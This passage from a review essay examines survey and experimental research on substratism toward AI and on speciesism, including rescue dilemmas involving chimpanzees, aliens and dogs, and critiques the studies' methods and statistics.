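| Moral expansiveness | How much moral concern they have for twelve entities, two of them artificial | −.18 (not significant after correction for multiple tests) |

The first coefficient is large. Each extra point of substratism went with about half a point more exclusion on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for demographics, science-fiction fandom, techno-animism and many other variables. But it is doubtful how much this association teaches us, because the two measures overlap. The predictor includes agreement that artificial beings always count for less than humans, and the outcome includes disagreement with "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too". Participants also gave both answers in the same sitting and on the same kind of scale.

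These questions differ slightly. Most people who rank a dog below a child still think it is possible to wrong a dog, and one could take the same view of a robot. The AIMS item about using artificial beings however we want is closer to a repeat, because if humans may do anything to a being, little they do to it could count as unfair. The .48 seems to be mostly evidence that people answer related questions consistently, and a much lower figure would have been surprising.

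The coefficients in the table shrink as the outcomes have less in common with the substratism items, which we would expect if shared content were producing them. However, a genuine prejudice against AI would produce the same pattern, because ten of the twelve entities in the expansiveness measure weren't artificial, and people prejudiced against robots have no obvious reason to care less about refugees or coral reefs.

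The result for future minds is more interesting. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far future AIs will have emotions, feelings, self-control and similar capacities. These ratings aren't moral judgements, so the result can't come from asking the same question twice. Participants who scored one point higher in substratism gave ratings about five points lower on average. Yet a substratist in the strict sense could expect future AIs to have rich emotional lives and still give them less moral weight.

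People who don't want AI to count may persuade themselves that it will never feel, as some meat-eaters may do with animals. Or people who expect AI to feel little may conclude that it counts for less, which is how Ann reasons about the horse. We can't tell from a single survey which came first. Pauketat and Anthis did adjust for a general tendency to see human-like minds in things, which they measured partly by asking whether the average robot has consciousness. This removes some of the effect of reasoning like Ann's from the .48. But their analysis treated ratings of future minds as an outcome, not a control, so much of that effect may remain. Their data are public, and rerunning the regression with those ratings as a control would be worthwhile.

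Substratism correlated with social dominance orientation at only .16, while speciesism correlates with it moderately. If people ranked AI low because they like ranking groups, substratism's correlation should be higher, so the result fits Ann's reasoning better than it fits prejudice. The evidence is weak, though, because few people in this liberal-leaning sample liked hierarchy much (the average was 2.26 out of 7), and a correlation with a trait that hardly varies is hard to detect.

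Behaviour would be a better test of concern than another opinion question. At the end of the survey, participants could donate part of a $2 bonus, and they gave 29 cents on average. However, donors mostly chose Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund, and the strongest predictor of giving was a diet that restricts animal products. The donations therefore provide some evidence about concern for animals but very little about concern for AI.

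### Respect, legal rights and a ban

The AIMS survey is better known for its headline percentages than for its substratism index. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on three nationally representative samples totaling 3,500 American adults. The main survey ran in late 2021 and again in spring 2023, and a supplement with different questions ran from May to July 2023. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, 38% supported granting them legal rights, and 69% supported banning the development of sentient AI.

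The results that appear to show the public wants to respect sentient AI, deny it rights and stop it from existing come from different groups of people. The figure for the ban comes from the supplement, and the other two come from the main survey, where support for the same ban was 61.5%.

Some of the apparent conflict disappears when we look at how far the groups have to overlap. In the main survey, support for legal rights (37.7%) and support for a ban (61.5%) add up to slightly less than 100%. It is therefore arithmetically possible that nobody supported both. Respect and the ban do have to overlap, since 71.1% and 61.5% add up to 132.6%, so about a third of the public must have favoured both. A similar share must have favoured respect without legal rights. (These bounds are rough because the percentages leave out people who chose "no opinion", and their number varies by question.)

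People in these overlaps can hold both views consistently. Someone can oppose breeding pugs because the dogs struggle to breathe and still be kind to pugs. Similarly, someone can support a ban on creating sentient AI and still think it should be treated with respect if it exists. Respect also requires little of people, whereas legal rights might limit what owners can do with their property. A person could reject legal rights for that reason, or because she can't imagine how a court would enforce them, and still think the AI's suffering matters as much as anyone's.

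Support for a ban is an especially poor guide to whether someone would care about a sentient AI that already existed. The question was partly inspired by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who wants a moratorium because artificial minds might suffer, but other people want a ban because they are afraid of AI. In the 2021 data, Pauketat and colleagues found that an index of caution, which combined support for this ban with support for bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot–human hybrids, correlated with seeing AI as a threat but not with moral consideration of sentient AI. Fear therefore probably explains more of the support than compassion does.

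Leaving out the "no opinion" answers also makes the public look more decided than it was. In 2021, 37.2% of participants with an opinion supported legal rights. About 18% chose "no opinion" on the average question of that type, so if this one was typical, only about 30% of all participants were in favour. These figures are also old. The most recent are from July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, and Anthis and colleagues planned to keep repeating the survey because they expected opinion to change.

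### Between a rock and an ant

Another way to measure concern for AI is to ask people to rate AI systems alongside other things. In a 2025 comparison, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues found that people rated every AI above a rock and below an ant as a moral patient. Rating AI below an ant could reflect strong prejudice, but we would also expect it from people who had no prejudice and simply thought that AI feels almost nothing.

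The model from the case of the horse and the woman multiplies the amount a being feels by the weight given to its feelings. Suppose a rock feels 0 and an ant feels 10. Ann gives all feelings full weight but thinks a chatbot feels only 2, so she rates it at 1 × 2 = 2. Ben thinks the chatbot feels 20, twice as much as the ant, but gives its feelings a tenth of the weight because it runs on silicon, so he rates it at 0.1 × 20 = 2. Both place the chatbot between the rock and the ant, but only Ben is a substratist.

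A researcher could ask how much the chatbot feels as well as how much it matters, and divide the second answer by the first. That would recover Ann's weight of 1 and Ben's of 0.1. But it fails for anyone who thinks the chatbot feels nothing, because zero times any weight is zero. A committed substratist and an unbiased person who both think this will give present AI the same ratings. Many people think present AI feels nothing. When Anthis and colleagues asked in 2023 whether any existing AI was sentient, 42% said no, 39% weren't sure, and 19% said yes.

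This disagreement also makes averages misleading. If a fifth of people rate chatbots at 40 and everyone else rates them at 0, the average is 8, just below the ant, although no one rated them at 8.

Differences between groups have the same ambiguity. Pauketat and Anthis found that the older generations in their sample excluded AI from moral consideration more than the younger ones did. Older people may be more substratist, or they may give feelings the same weight as younger people do but be less likely to think that AI has them. In the 2023 AIMS data, 11% of participants aged 55 or over thought that some existing AI was sentient, compared with 26% of those aged 18 to 35.

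Pauketat and Anthis also asked whether artificial beings' feelings are worth the same as human feelings, a question closer to Singer's principle. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (definitely), the average was 1.92 for AIs that existed in 2021 and 3.15 for future AIs. Participants had no particular reason to think future AIs would be made of something other than computer hardware, but they expected them to have much more emotional capacity. Many of the low answers about present AIs therefore probably came from participants who thought those AIs had no feelings to value. The average for future AIs is still below the midpoint, and substratism could explain some of that remaining gap.

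The AIMS questions about sentient AI are an attempt to avoid this problem. The survey defined sentience at the start and repeated the definition on each page that used the word. Agreement was generally higher when a question specified sentient AI than when it covered all AI. It rose from 56% to 71% that AIs deserve respect, from 46% to 65% that physically damaging them without their consent is wrong, and from 27% to 38% that they should have legal rights. The questions didn't change what the AIs were made of, so beliefs about sentience seem to matter a good deal.

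I would trust the size of these differences more if people taking the same survey had been randomly assigned one of the two wordings. Instead, the questions about sentient AI were in the main survey and those about all AI were in the supplement, which focused more on the dangers of AI. Both surveys asked about a ban on sentient AI, and support was eight points higher in the supplement. A fifteen-point gap between the surveys may therefore be partly due to the context of the questions as well as the word "sentient". Experiments that vary only the description of an AI's sentience avoid this problem.

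Participants may also not have accepted that the AI described was sentient. In the 2023 main survey, 24% said that AI could never be sentient, and another 38% weren't sure. If these people disagree that sentient AI deserves respect, they may be rejecting the idea of sentient AI or thinking of a chatbot they already use. The supplement stated the condition more explicitly, asking what we should do if a large language model develops the capacity to suffer. It found that 68% agreed that we must not cause it unnecessary suffering, and 50% that we must respect its personhood. Someone could agree with the first statement and still be strongly substratist, because they could think that almost any human convenience makes the suffering necessary.

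In 2021, 48% of AIMS participants agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle, and participants gave significantly more support to including animals and the environment. This is the best sign in the AIMS data of a bias against artificial minds, because the environment as a whole has no feelings and people who judged only by sentience should have ranked it last. But participants may have been thinking of the animals that live in it, or of how much humans depend on it. They may also have preferred natural things to manufactured ones, which would be a bias about origin rather than substrate.

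Another AIMS question would have come closer to testing substrate alone if it had included a living human. Participants rated how much moral concern they should show for eleven kinds of AI, from 1 (less) to 5 (more). Exact digital copies of human brains scored highest, at 3.43, and video game characters scored lowest, at 2.46. Substrate can't explain the differences among the eleven, because they all run on computer hardware. Comparing ratings of a living human and the copied brain would have been close to a test of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle, since an exact copy should have the same functionality as the original. The researchers would still have had to ask whether participants thought the copy was conscious.

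## Rescue dilemmas that hold mental capacity equal

In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert, Kahane and Faber separated species from mental capacity by describing pairs of beings with equal minds. The beings included mentally impaired humans, unusually clever chimpanzees and imaginary aliens. They recruited 2,217 Americans online for six studies and kept the answers of 1,919.

Ann put the woman before the horse only because she thought the horse felt less. If she accepts a dilemma's description of a human and an animal as equal in mental capacity, she has no reason to favour the human. Ben and Carla still have a reason to, because Ben discounts animals' pain and Carla is loyal to her own kind.

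### A human and a chimpanzee with the same abilities

In Study 1a, participants first read that some chimpanzees have far greater mental capacities than scientists once assumed, and that training might increase them further. They then read about scientists who had brought chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans together to study how they solve puzzles. Some of the humans and some of the chimpanzees had "lower mental capacity", which meant they could communicate only in a rudimentary way, acted mostly on instinct, weren't self-aware and couldn't feel grief or guilt. The others had "higher mental capacity", which meant they had some language, some self-awareness, a basic sense of right and wrong, simple plans for the future, and feelings such as grief. The text stressed that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same capacities, and that all could feel pain equally.

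Participants then rated each of the four kinds of individual from 0 to 100 on mental capacities and on ability to feel pain. The researchers excluded 41 people who rated the chimpanzees' mental capacities at least five points below those of humans at the same level, and a few who failed attention checks, which left 250.

In each dilemma, two individuals had a lethal disease and there was medicine for only one. Participants rated which one they should save from an ethical perspective, from 1 (definitely the first) to 7 (definitely the second), with 4 meaning that saving either was equally right. They were therefore not forced to favour one over the other. The percentages below count any answer on the human's side of the midpoint as favouring the human, whether it was a 1 or a 3.

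| Human's capacity | Chimpanzee's capacity | Favoured the human | Equally right | Favoured the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Higher | Higher | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Higher | Lower | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Lower | Higher | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |

When the capacities were equal, only about a fifth of participants gave the answer we would expect from Ann. The result in the bottom row is even harder to explain by capacity. People who considered only capacity would have favoured the chimpanzee, but fewer than one in seven participants did.

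Mental capacity still made some difference. The share of people who favoured a lower-capacity human over a chimpanzee fell from 77.2% when the chimpanzee had lower capacity to 66.0% when it had higher capacity. In all four comparisons, people who scored higher on the Speciesism Scale favoured the human more, which is some evidence that the scale and the dilemmas measure a common attitude.

Everyone in Study 1a's dilemmas had far lower mental capacity than a typical adult human, so people might still give full standing to a chimpanzee that could reason as well as a typical adult human. Study 1b tested this with 253 participants, who read about real research on enhancing human cognition and the possibility of using the same technology on chimpanzees. Each dilemma paired a human with a chimpanzee, and each of the two had an animal-level, human-level or above-human-level mind, which gave nine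 pairs. The researchers sorted the pairs into three types and averaged each participant's answers within each type.

When the human had the higher mental capacity, 85.0% favoured saving the human, compared with 70.0% when the capacities were equal and 53.3% when the chimpanzee had the higher capacity. In the last case, 28.9% favoured the chimpanzee and 17.8% thought that saving either was equally right. One sentence in the article says that the 53.3% chose the chimpanzee, but its table shows that they chose the human. This figure is not statistically distinguishable from half, so it is uncertain whether most people would save a human over a cleverer chimpanzee, although nearly twice as many favoured the human as the chimpanzee.

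In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) used a fairy tale to give humans and monkeys equal minds. In the story, a magical snowfall long ago made some humans and monkeys much smarter and others much less smart, and their descendants inherited the change. Participants chose which of two sinking boats to save. Saving the human scored −1, saving the monkey scored 1, and "cannot decide" scored 0. When the human and the monkey were equally smart, the average was about −0.6 among both the 64 American adults and the 91 Spanish adults, so the preference for humans held with a different animal, story and country. When the monkey was really smart and the human was not, the average in both countries was only −0.16, which is too close to zero to establish a preference with samples of this size.

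The preference for a less capable human is clear in Study 1a and almost absent here, perhaps because the gap in capacity is larger. The better-endowed chimpanzees in Study 1a had only some language and could make only basic plans. The smart monkeys in the fairy tale could speak, solve difficult puzzles and plan for the future, and the less smart humans could do none of these things. People seem to prefer the human when the animal is a little more capable and to be divided when it is far more capable.

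### Capacity among members of the same species

Participants also chose between two members of the same species. In Study 1a, 48.0% favoured saving the more capable of two chimpanzees, but 32.4% favoured saving the more capable of two humans. Nearly everyone else thought saving either was equally right. In Study 1b, the figures were 61.7% for chimpanzees and 51.4% for humans.

Someone who thinks, as Singer does, that death is a greater loss for a being with a richer mental life has a reason to save the more capable individual. That reason doesn't depend on species, so it can't explain why capacity counted for more among chimpanzees than among humans. It looks as if some participants believed that all human lives are equal, whatever a person's abilities, but didn't apply this principle to chimpanzees. *Humans first* suggests that applying the principle only to humans is itself a form of speciesism.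 In support of this, Speciesism Scale scores predicted favouring the more capable chimpanzee but not favouring the more capable human. However, participants may have been reluctant to say that one disabled person should die before another, even if they thought so.

The later fairy-tale experiments found no clear sign that mental capacity matters more among animals than among humans. American adults favoured the smarter of two humans by 0.50 on average and the smarter of two monkeys by 0.52. For Spanish adults, the figures were 0.37 and 0.48. Caviola and colleagues now describe the earlier evidence as weak and not robust. But the later experiments had smaller samples and gave participants only three possible answers, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest difference.

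### Aliens and the typical member of a species

Someone who prioritizes an impaired human over a cleverer chimpanzee doesn't necessarily think that species matters in itself. Philosophers including Carl Cohen and T. M. Scanlon have argued that an individual's moral status depends on what members of its species are typically like. On this view, a severely impaired human has the same status as other humans because humans typically reason and plan, and a brilliant chimpanzee doesn't gain that status by being an exception. If participants reasoned this way, the results of Study 1a would come from their beliefs about each species' typical capacities, and they could in principle apply the same standard to any species.

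Study 2 tested this with 559 participants and an imaginary alien species, the Atlans. One group read that typical Atlans have complex language, culture and politics, but that a few are severely disabled and have minds like a typical monkey's. A second group read that typical Atlans have basic minds and that a few are exceptionally advanced. The researchers could therefore compare two Atlans with the same basic mind, one disabled and one typical of its species. A third group read about monkeys, some of them exceptionally advanced. Participants decided whom to help when they could save, treat or relieve only one individual, and the midpoint of the scale now meant flipping a coin.

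| Non-human species | Favoured the humans | Flipped a coin | Favoured the non-humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typically advanced Atlans | 55.1% | 36.4% | 8.6% |
| Typically basic Atlans | 60.2% | 32.0% | 7.7% |
| Monkeys | 85.3% | 8.4% | 6.3% |

The researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of Atlan and concluded that people don't go by the typical capacity of a species. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because typical capacity might have a small effect that the study couldn't detect. In each of the four pairs of a human and an Atlan, participants leaned a little less towards the human when the Atlans were typically advanced, as the theory predicts. With about 185 people in each group, the true difference in the share favouring humans could be as large as fifteen percentage points.

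The preference for humans over typically advanced Atlans is better evidence against the theory. The typical mental capacity of these Atlans' species matches that of humans, so people who followed the theory would have had no preference when the two individuals also had equal minds. Instead, the average answers were about a point on the human's side of the midpoint, at 3.02 when both had basic minds and 3.09 when both had advanced ones. The preference disappeared only when the human had a basic mind and the typically advanced Atlan had an advanced one, where the average was 4.03.

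The result also bears on Shelly Kagan's argument, discussed in the 2019 review *The Speciesism Debate*, that most people may be personists. Personists give special weight to persons, meaning beings that can reason and are aware of themselves over time. Kagan considers a version in which beings that could have been persons also get some of this weight. This includes a severely impaired human, who could have been a person if her brain had developed differently, but not an ordinary chimpanzee. Someone who holds this version could favour the human in the lower-capacity pair of Study 1a, but has no reason to favour a typical human over a typically advanced Atlan, since both are persons.

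Study 2 is weaker than the chimpanzee studies in one respect, because participants didn't rate the minds of the individuals in the dilemmas and the comprehension check covered only the typical member of each species. Some participants may have forgotten which Atlans were the exceptions, and this would make typical capacity seem less important than it is.

### What a chimpanzee or an alien ought to do

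The rescuer in all these dilemmas was a human, so absolutists like Ben and relativists like Carla would give the same answers. To tell the two groups apart, the researchers changed the rescuer.

Participants in Study 3a read about relatively smart chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans of comparable ability, who had a basic sense of right and wrong. An accident had locked some of them inside a research facility, and only one rescuer could get food to them, either to the humans or to the chimpanzees. The rescuer was a human for some participants and a chimpanzee for others. When participants had to pick one group, 79% said that the human rescuer should feed the humans, and 60% said that the chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees. Both figures would be 100% if everyone were a relativist, and the second would be zero if everyone were an absolutist.

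A simple model gives a rough idea of how common each view is. Suppose that relativists want each rescuer to feed its own kind, that absolutists want both rescuers to feed the humans, and that everyone else is indifferent and picks at random. Call the three shares *R*, *A* and *I*. Then:

- Human rescuer feeds humans: *R* + *A* + *I*/2 = 0.79
- Chimpanzee rescuer feeds chimpanzees: *R* + *I*/2 = 0.60
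- Everyone is in one group: *R* + *A* + *I* = 1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *A* = 0.19, and substituting gives *I* = 0.42 and *R* = 0.39. On these assumptions, about two in five participants were relativists, one in five were absolutists, and the rest didn't mind who got the food.

Study 3b let its 214 participants choose a coin flip, which provides a partial check on these estimates. It added a second alien species, the Bredlans, and gave all three species advanced, humanlike minds. The rescuer was either a human or an Atlan.

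| Who needs help | Rescuer | Save the first | Flip a coin | Save the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or Atlan | Human | 55.8% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
| Human or Atlan | Atlan | 13.6% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Atlan or Bredlan | Human | 2.9% | 95.2% | 1.9% |
| Atlan or Bredlan | Atlan | 45.5% | 48.2% | 6.3% |
| Human or Bredlan | Human | 48.1% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| Human or Bredlan | Atlan | 18.2% | 71.8% | 10.0% |

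When an Atlan chose between saving an Atlan and a human, 40.1% of participants gave the relativist answer, 13.6% gave the absolutist one and 46.3% wanted a coin flip. These shares are close to the estimates from Study 3a. Relativists and absolutists agree that a human rescuer should save the human, so the shares imply that 53.7% of participants would give that answer. The actual figure was 55.8%. The close match may be partly luck. The model also puts each person in a single group, though people might hold a mixture of these views.

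The choice between an Atlan and a Bredlan provides strong evidence of relativism. When the rescuer was human, 95.2% of participants wanted the rescuer to flip a coin, so they had no general preference for one alien species over the other. When the rescuer was an Atlan, 45.5% wanted it to save the Atlan. Nothing about the two individuals had changed, so many people must think that belonging to the same species in itself gives a rescuer a reason to save someone.

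The evidence for absolutism is weaker. The clearest test is an Atlan's choice between a human and a Bredlan, since neither belongs to the rescuer's species. Of the 110 people who answered, 20 favoured the human, 11 favoured the Bredlan, and 79 wanted a coin flip. The average answer favoured the human by a small but statistically significant margin. Some relativists may have found it hard to stop siding with humans when they imagined being an Atlan, and so answered like absolutists.

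The researchers expected religious participants to be more absolutist, because several religions give humans a special place, but they found no significant association. They also suggest that absolutism may be largely implicit, and that most people who show it might not endorse it if someone pointed it out. If so, it is unlikely to be a considered moral view, but none of the studies asked participants to reconsider their answers.

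In Study 3a, the researchers excluded 109 of 503 participants, mostly for misunderstanding the task. For example, 14% thought the question was whether humans or chimpanzees are more moral. The tests' degrees of freedom imply that 226 people remained in the human-rescuer group and only 168 in the chimpanzee-rescuer group. If the groups started out equal, the first lost about one in ten people and the second one in three. Despite random assignment, the remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than the rescuer they read about. The researchers found the same pattern when they reran the analyses with everyone included, so the exclusions probably didn't create the result. But the misunderstandings suggest that many people struggle with the idea of what a chimpanzee ethically ought to do.

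### Monkeys, aliens and harm

People often accept partiality in helping, as when a father saves his own child first, but they are usually less tolerant of harming an outsider to benefit their own group. Study 4 tested whether people also put humans first when this meant harming a non-human. Its 249 participants read about either Atlans or monkeys, both described as typically having basic minds. Some participants chose between helping a human and helping the non-human. The others read that the only way to help a human was to actively harm the non-human.

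| Dilemma | Atlan | Monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Would help the human before the non-human | 63.3% | 81.8% |
| Would harm the non-human to help a human | 35.1% | 57% |

Participants were less willing to harm a non-human than to leave it without help, whichever species it belonged to. They also treated monkeys worse than Atlans in both dilemmas, by about twenty percentage points, although they rated a typical Atlan and a typical monkey as having similar mental capacities and being about equally human-like. They rated the monkey as much more of an animal, at 6.50 out of 7 against 4.28 for the Atlan. The researchers interpret this as a possible bias against animals as such, separate from loyalty to humans. They call the finding exploratory and offer other explanations, including that participants felt a special obligation towards aliens or found advanced monkeys harder to imagine. Lifespan could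 also matter, because people know that monkeys live much shorter lives than humans but don't know how long an Atlan lives.

The two rows of the table are not directly comparable. In the helping dilemma, participants chose between two acts of help, whereas in the harming dilemma they could refuse to act. The harming dilemma also didn't specify how severe the harm was or how much it would help. One participant may have imagined pricking a monkey's finger to save a life, and another killing it to cure a headache. Because no participants read about harming one human to help another, Study 4 can't show how much extra protection humans get.

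Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, describe two experiments that did include such a comparison. Participants judged whether it was right to kill 10 individuals to develop a vaccine that would save 100 others of the same species. In one experiment, 103 participants read about either chimpanzees or severely impaired humans with lower cognitive capacities than chimpanzees. They judged the killing more wrong when the victims were human. (The size of the difference is unclear. The article gives the chimpanzee average as 6.72 out of 7 with a standard deviation of 1.68, but a seven-point scale with that average can't produce a standard deviation above about 1.3.)

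The other experiment separated species from the ability to feel by comparing puppies, described to participants as extremely sensitive to pleasure and pain, with human patients who had permanently lost all such feeling. The 203 participants judged killing the patients more wrong (3.10, where 1 is absolutely wrong) than killing the puppies (3.80), even though they thought the puppies could suffer more. A belief that humans suffer more can't explain this, but participants might have considered what the patients had wanted before they lost consciousness, or the patients' families.

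### Whether species is the only explanation left

Researchers infer speciesism from these studies by elimination. People still favour the human when mental capacities are equal, so something else must matter to them, and species membership is the simplest candidate. Kahane and Caviola admit that they can't completely rule out some other valuable property that humans have and animals lack, but think it "rather unlikely".

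Participants may not have believed that the capacities were equal. The researchers take the ratings in Study 1a as a sign that they did, but participants gave these ratings just after reading that the human and the chimpanzee had exactly the same capacities, so a sceptic could easily have repeated what the text said. The 41 people who rated the chimpanzees lower expressed their doubts on the slider, but we don't know how many others had doubts and didn't report them.

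Excluding these 41 people is defensible. The researchers point out that people may play down animals' minds because they want to devalue animals, and Study 1a was designed to measure what remains when such reasoning is absent. But the sample may have lost some of its most committed speciesists, as well as people with honest doubts. The exclusions can't have created the majority for the human, though. In the higher-capacity pair, 195 of the 250 remaining participants favoured the human. If none of the 41 had done so, the share would have been 195 of 291, or 67%, and if all of them had, it would have been 81%. The researchers found the same pattern when they reran their analysis without any exclusions, and again after additionally removing people who rated chimpanzees' capacity for suffering lower.

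Participants may instead have accepted that the capacities were equal overall but imagined differences in detail. For example, they might have thought that the humans were better at moral judgement and the chimpanzees at practical reasoning, and given moral judgement more weight. The researchers reply that the text listed a wide range of capacities and said they were exactly the same, and that severe impairment makes hidden talents unlikely. They don't themselves believe that impaired humans have the same minds as any animal, but used this wording to stop participants from considering such differences. Their reply is most convincing for the lower-capacity pair, because the description rules out self-awareness, moral judgement, planning and complex feelings. Yet 77.2% favoured the human in that pair, almost the same share as in the higher-capacity pair.

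The studies control less well for differences that have nothing to do with the mind. Caviola and colleagues say that their experiments didn't control for lifespan, wellbeing or similarity to humans, among other factors. Suppose Ann expects the human in Study 1a to live another 50 years and the chimpanzee another 25. If she values every year of life equally, she will save the human, and her choice will count as favouring humans even though she gives no weight to species. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals*, also mention special duties to dependants and the benefits that a human might bring to others.

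Study 3b helps address this objection, because a longer lifespan is as good a reason for an Atlan to save someone as it is for a human. When the rescuer changed from a human to an Atlan, the share of participants who favoured the human over the Bredlan fell from 48.1% to 18.2%. Loyalty to one's own species can explain that fall, but an impartial advantage such as lifespan can't. Such an advantage could, however, explain why 18.2% still wanted the Atlan to save the human. The objection therefore weakens the case for absolutism more than the case for relativism, even though only absolutism implies that humans are worth more.

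Jotautaitė and colleagues gave the six disease dilemmas from Study 1a to eight AI language models, and most of the answers were what we would expect if only capacity mattered. All eight models gave the midpoint answer when the human and the chimpanzee had equal capacities. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacity, six favoured the chimpanzee and two gave the midpoint. These results show that the wording of the dilemmas doesn't force anyone to favour the human. They aren't evidence about what people think, and the study or arguments like Singer's may have been in the models' training data.

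Nobody has met an Atlan or a chimpanzee with a human-level mind, so judgements about them may have little to do with how people treat real animals. The researchers concede this but reply that the main effects also appeared in the more realistic studies, 1a and 3a, and that films and novels have given people practice at imagining intelligent aliens. They also say that many of their questions can't be tested without imaginary cases. That seems right for distinguishing relativism from absolutism, because no real animal faces a moral choice between its own species and ours.

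The rescue studies may also exaggerate how much species matters when victims face pain rather than death. In *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025) report three studies with 472 participants. People thought it worse to torture an animal than to kill it, while for humans the difference was smaller or reversed. Beliefs about the victims' minds explained part of this, and an aversion to human deaths explained more. After the researchers adjusted for beliefs about minds, species played a smaller role in judgements about suffering than in judgements about killing. A dilemma about painkillers, like the one with the horse and the woman, would therefore test Singer's principle more directly than one about medicine for a lethal disease.

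## How many animals for one human: number trade-offs in children and adults

A choice between one human and one chimpanzee shows which one a participant values more, but not how much more. Someone who thinks the human matters slightly more gives the same answer as someone who thinks the human matters a thousand times more. Researchers try to tell these people apart by varying the number of individuals on each side.

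### From a choice to a weight

If a human life has a weight of 1 and a dog's life has a weight of *w*, a person who adds up these weights and saves the group with the larger total will save one human over *k* dogs only if 1 > *k* × *w*, that is, if *w* < 1/*k*. If she saves one human over 100 dogs, her choice implies that she gives a dog's life less than a hundredth of the weight of a human's. If she saves the 100 dogs instead, *w* is above 1/100, so she may think a dog is worth as much as a human or only a fiftieth as much.

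Further choices narrow the range. If she saves one human over 10 dogs but 100 dogs over one human, *w* lies between 1/100 and 1/10. If she saves one dog over two humans, *w* is above 2.

The weight covers a whole life, so it includes beliefs about how much a dog loses by dying. Ann, who counts equal interests equally, may expect the human to live another 40 years and the dog another 10, which reduces the dog's weight to a quarter of the human's. To save one human over 100 dogs, she must also think that a year of life is worth less than a twenty-fifth as much to a dog as to a human. She may well believe that, but saving one human over one dog would not require so strong a belief.

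No single weight *w* for a dog's life relative to a human's can describe the view of someone who doesn't add lives up. Suppose Emil would save one human over any number of dogs. Then *w* has to be below 1/*k* for every number of dogs *k*, which leaves only zero. But zero is wrong too, because Emil would wade into a river to save a dog if no human were in danger. An experiment that stops at 100 dogs can't distinguish him from someone who thinks a dog is worth 1/200 of a human.

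Faye thinks that each individual can lose only one life and that nobody suffers the combined loss, so she would toss a coin between saving one human and saving five. When she saves one human over 100 dogs, she compares the human with each dog in turn and prefers the human every time. She could value a dog at nine-tenths of a human and still make this choice, because she doesn't add the dogs' value together.

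Kahane and Caviola conclude from their experiments on killing that people regard humans as deserving greater moral protections than animals, even animals with higher cognitive capacities. Many people may, to some extent, treat such a protection as a prohibition, in which case no number of animals saved would justify killing a human.

A researcher can learn something from the number of animals at which a person changes her answer. Someone who saves one human over 10 dogs but not over 100 must be adding the dogs up, at least roughly. Someone who never changes her answer may give dogs a tiny weight, or may think like Emil or Faye.

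### Boats with people, dogs and pigs

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks, Caviola and colleagues gave dilemmas of this kind to American adults and to children aged 5 to 9. They recruited 622 people for two studies and kept 554 after exclusions.

In Study 1, 207 children and 222 adults imagined two sinking boats whose passengers couldn't swim. They could save one boat, or answer "can't decide" if the choice was too hard. Four dilemmas put one person in one boat and 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs in the other. Three put one dog in one boat and 2, 10 or 100 people in the other. Seven more used the same numbers with pigs instead of dogs. Research assistants first took the children through a practice choice between one bike and ten pens, explained what each answer would mean, and let them change their minds. The adults read the same task online.

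| Dilemma | Group | Saved the human | Saved the animal | Couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human or one dog | Children | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| One human or one dog | Adults | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| One human or one pig | Children | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| One human or one pig | Adults | 93% | 3% | 4% |

Most children saved 10 dogs over one human, and most also saved 10 pigs over one human. When the choice was between 100 dogs and one human, 71% of children saved the dogs and 61% of adults saved the human. The article's abstract describes "almost all adults" as saving one human over 100 dogs or pigs, which overstates the result for dogs.

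The contrast at 100 dogs is less dramatic than it sounds, because a child who thinks a dog is worth a fiftieth of a human should save the 100 dogs, and few people would call that child an egalitarian. The majorities at 10 dogs are more informative, since they imply a weight above a tenth. The one-against-one dilemmas are more informative still, but their interpretation depends on the 37% of children who couldn't decide between a human and a dog. Wilks and colleagues say that many children valued a dog's life as much as a human's. Some of the undecided presumably did, but others may have found the question upsetting. A child who values them equally should readily save two dogs over one human, so the public data could be used to check how many of the undecided children made a choice when there were two dogs.

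The researchers also combined each person's seven answers about dogs into one score, and did the same for pigs. Each dilemma is worth log₂(2*x*) points, where *x* is the larger number of beings, so a choice between one human and 100 animals is worth 7.6 points and a choice between one human and one animal is worth 1. Scores range from −14.96, for people who always save the animals, to 14.96, for people who always save the humans. Because 14.96 is the total for the dilemmas with 1, 2, 10 and 100 animals, saving the larger group apparently adds no points. People gain points by saving one human over one or more animals, and lose points by saving one animal over one or more humans.

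| | Children's average (standard deviation) | Adults' average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over dogs | 0.24 (6.66) | 9.89 (7.47) |
| Humans over pigs | 4.58 (6.41) | 12.3 (5.43) |

The children's average score for dogs is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is meant to indicate equal moral status. But if each child had valued dogs and humans equally, every score would have been within about a point of zero, and the standard deviation of 6.66 is far too large for that. Some children must have strongly favoured humans and others dogs, to the point of saving one dog over several people, so the apparent equality is partly a result of averaging their scores.

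Study 1 asked participants whom they would save, so their answers might reflect their preferences more than their moral views. In Study 2, 61 children and 64 adults instead predicted the choices of "Mr. X", who always does the right thing. Children's averages rose slightly, to 1.74 for dogs and 5.15 for pigs. Adults' averages were again far higher, at 10.66 and 12.02. The children now favoured humans over dogs by a small but significant margin. This result could be due to chance in a sample of this size, or some children may have preferred the dog but suspected that Mr. X wouldn't. Wilks and colleagues add that children may have been reporting what they thought adults consider right.

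### Species or cleverness

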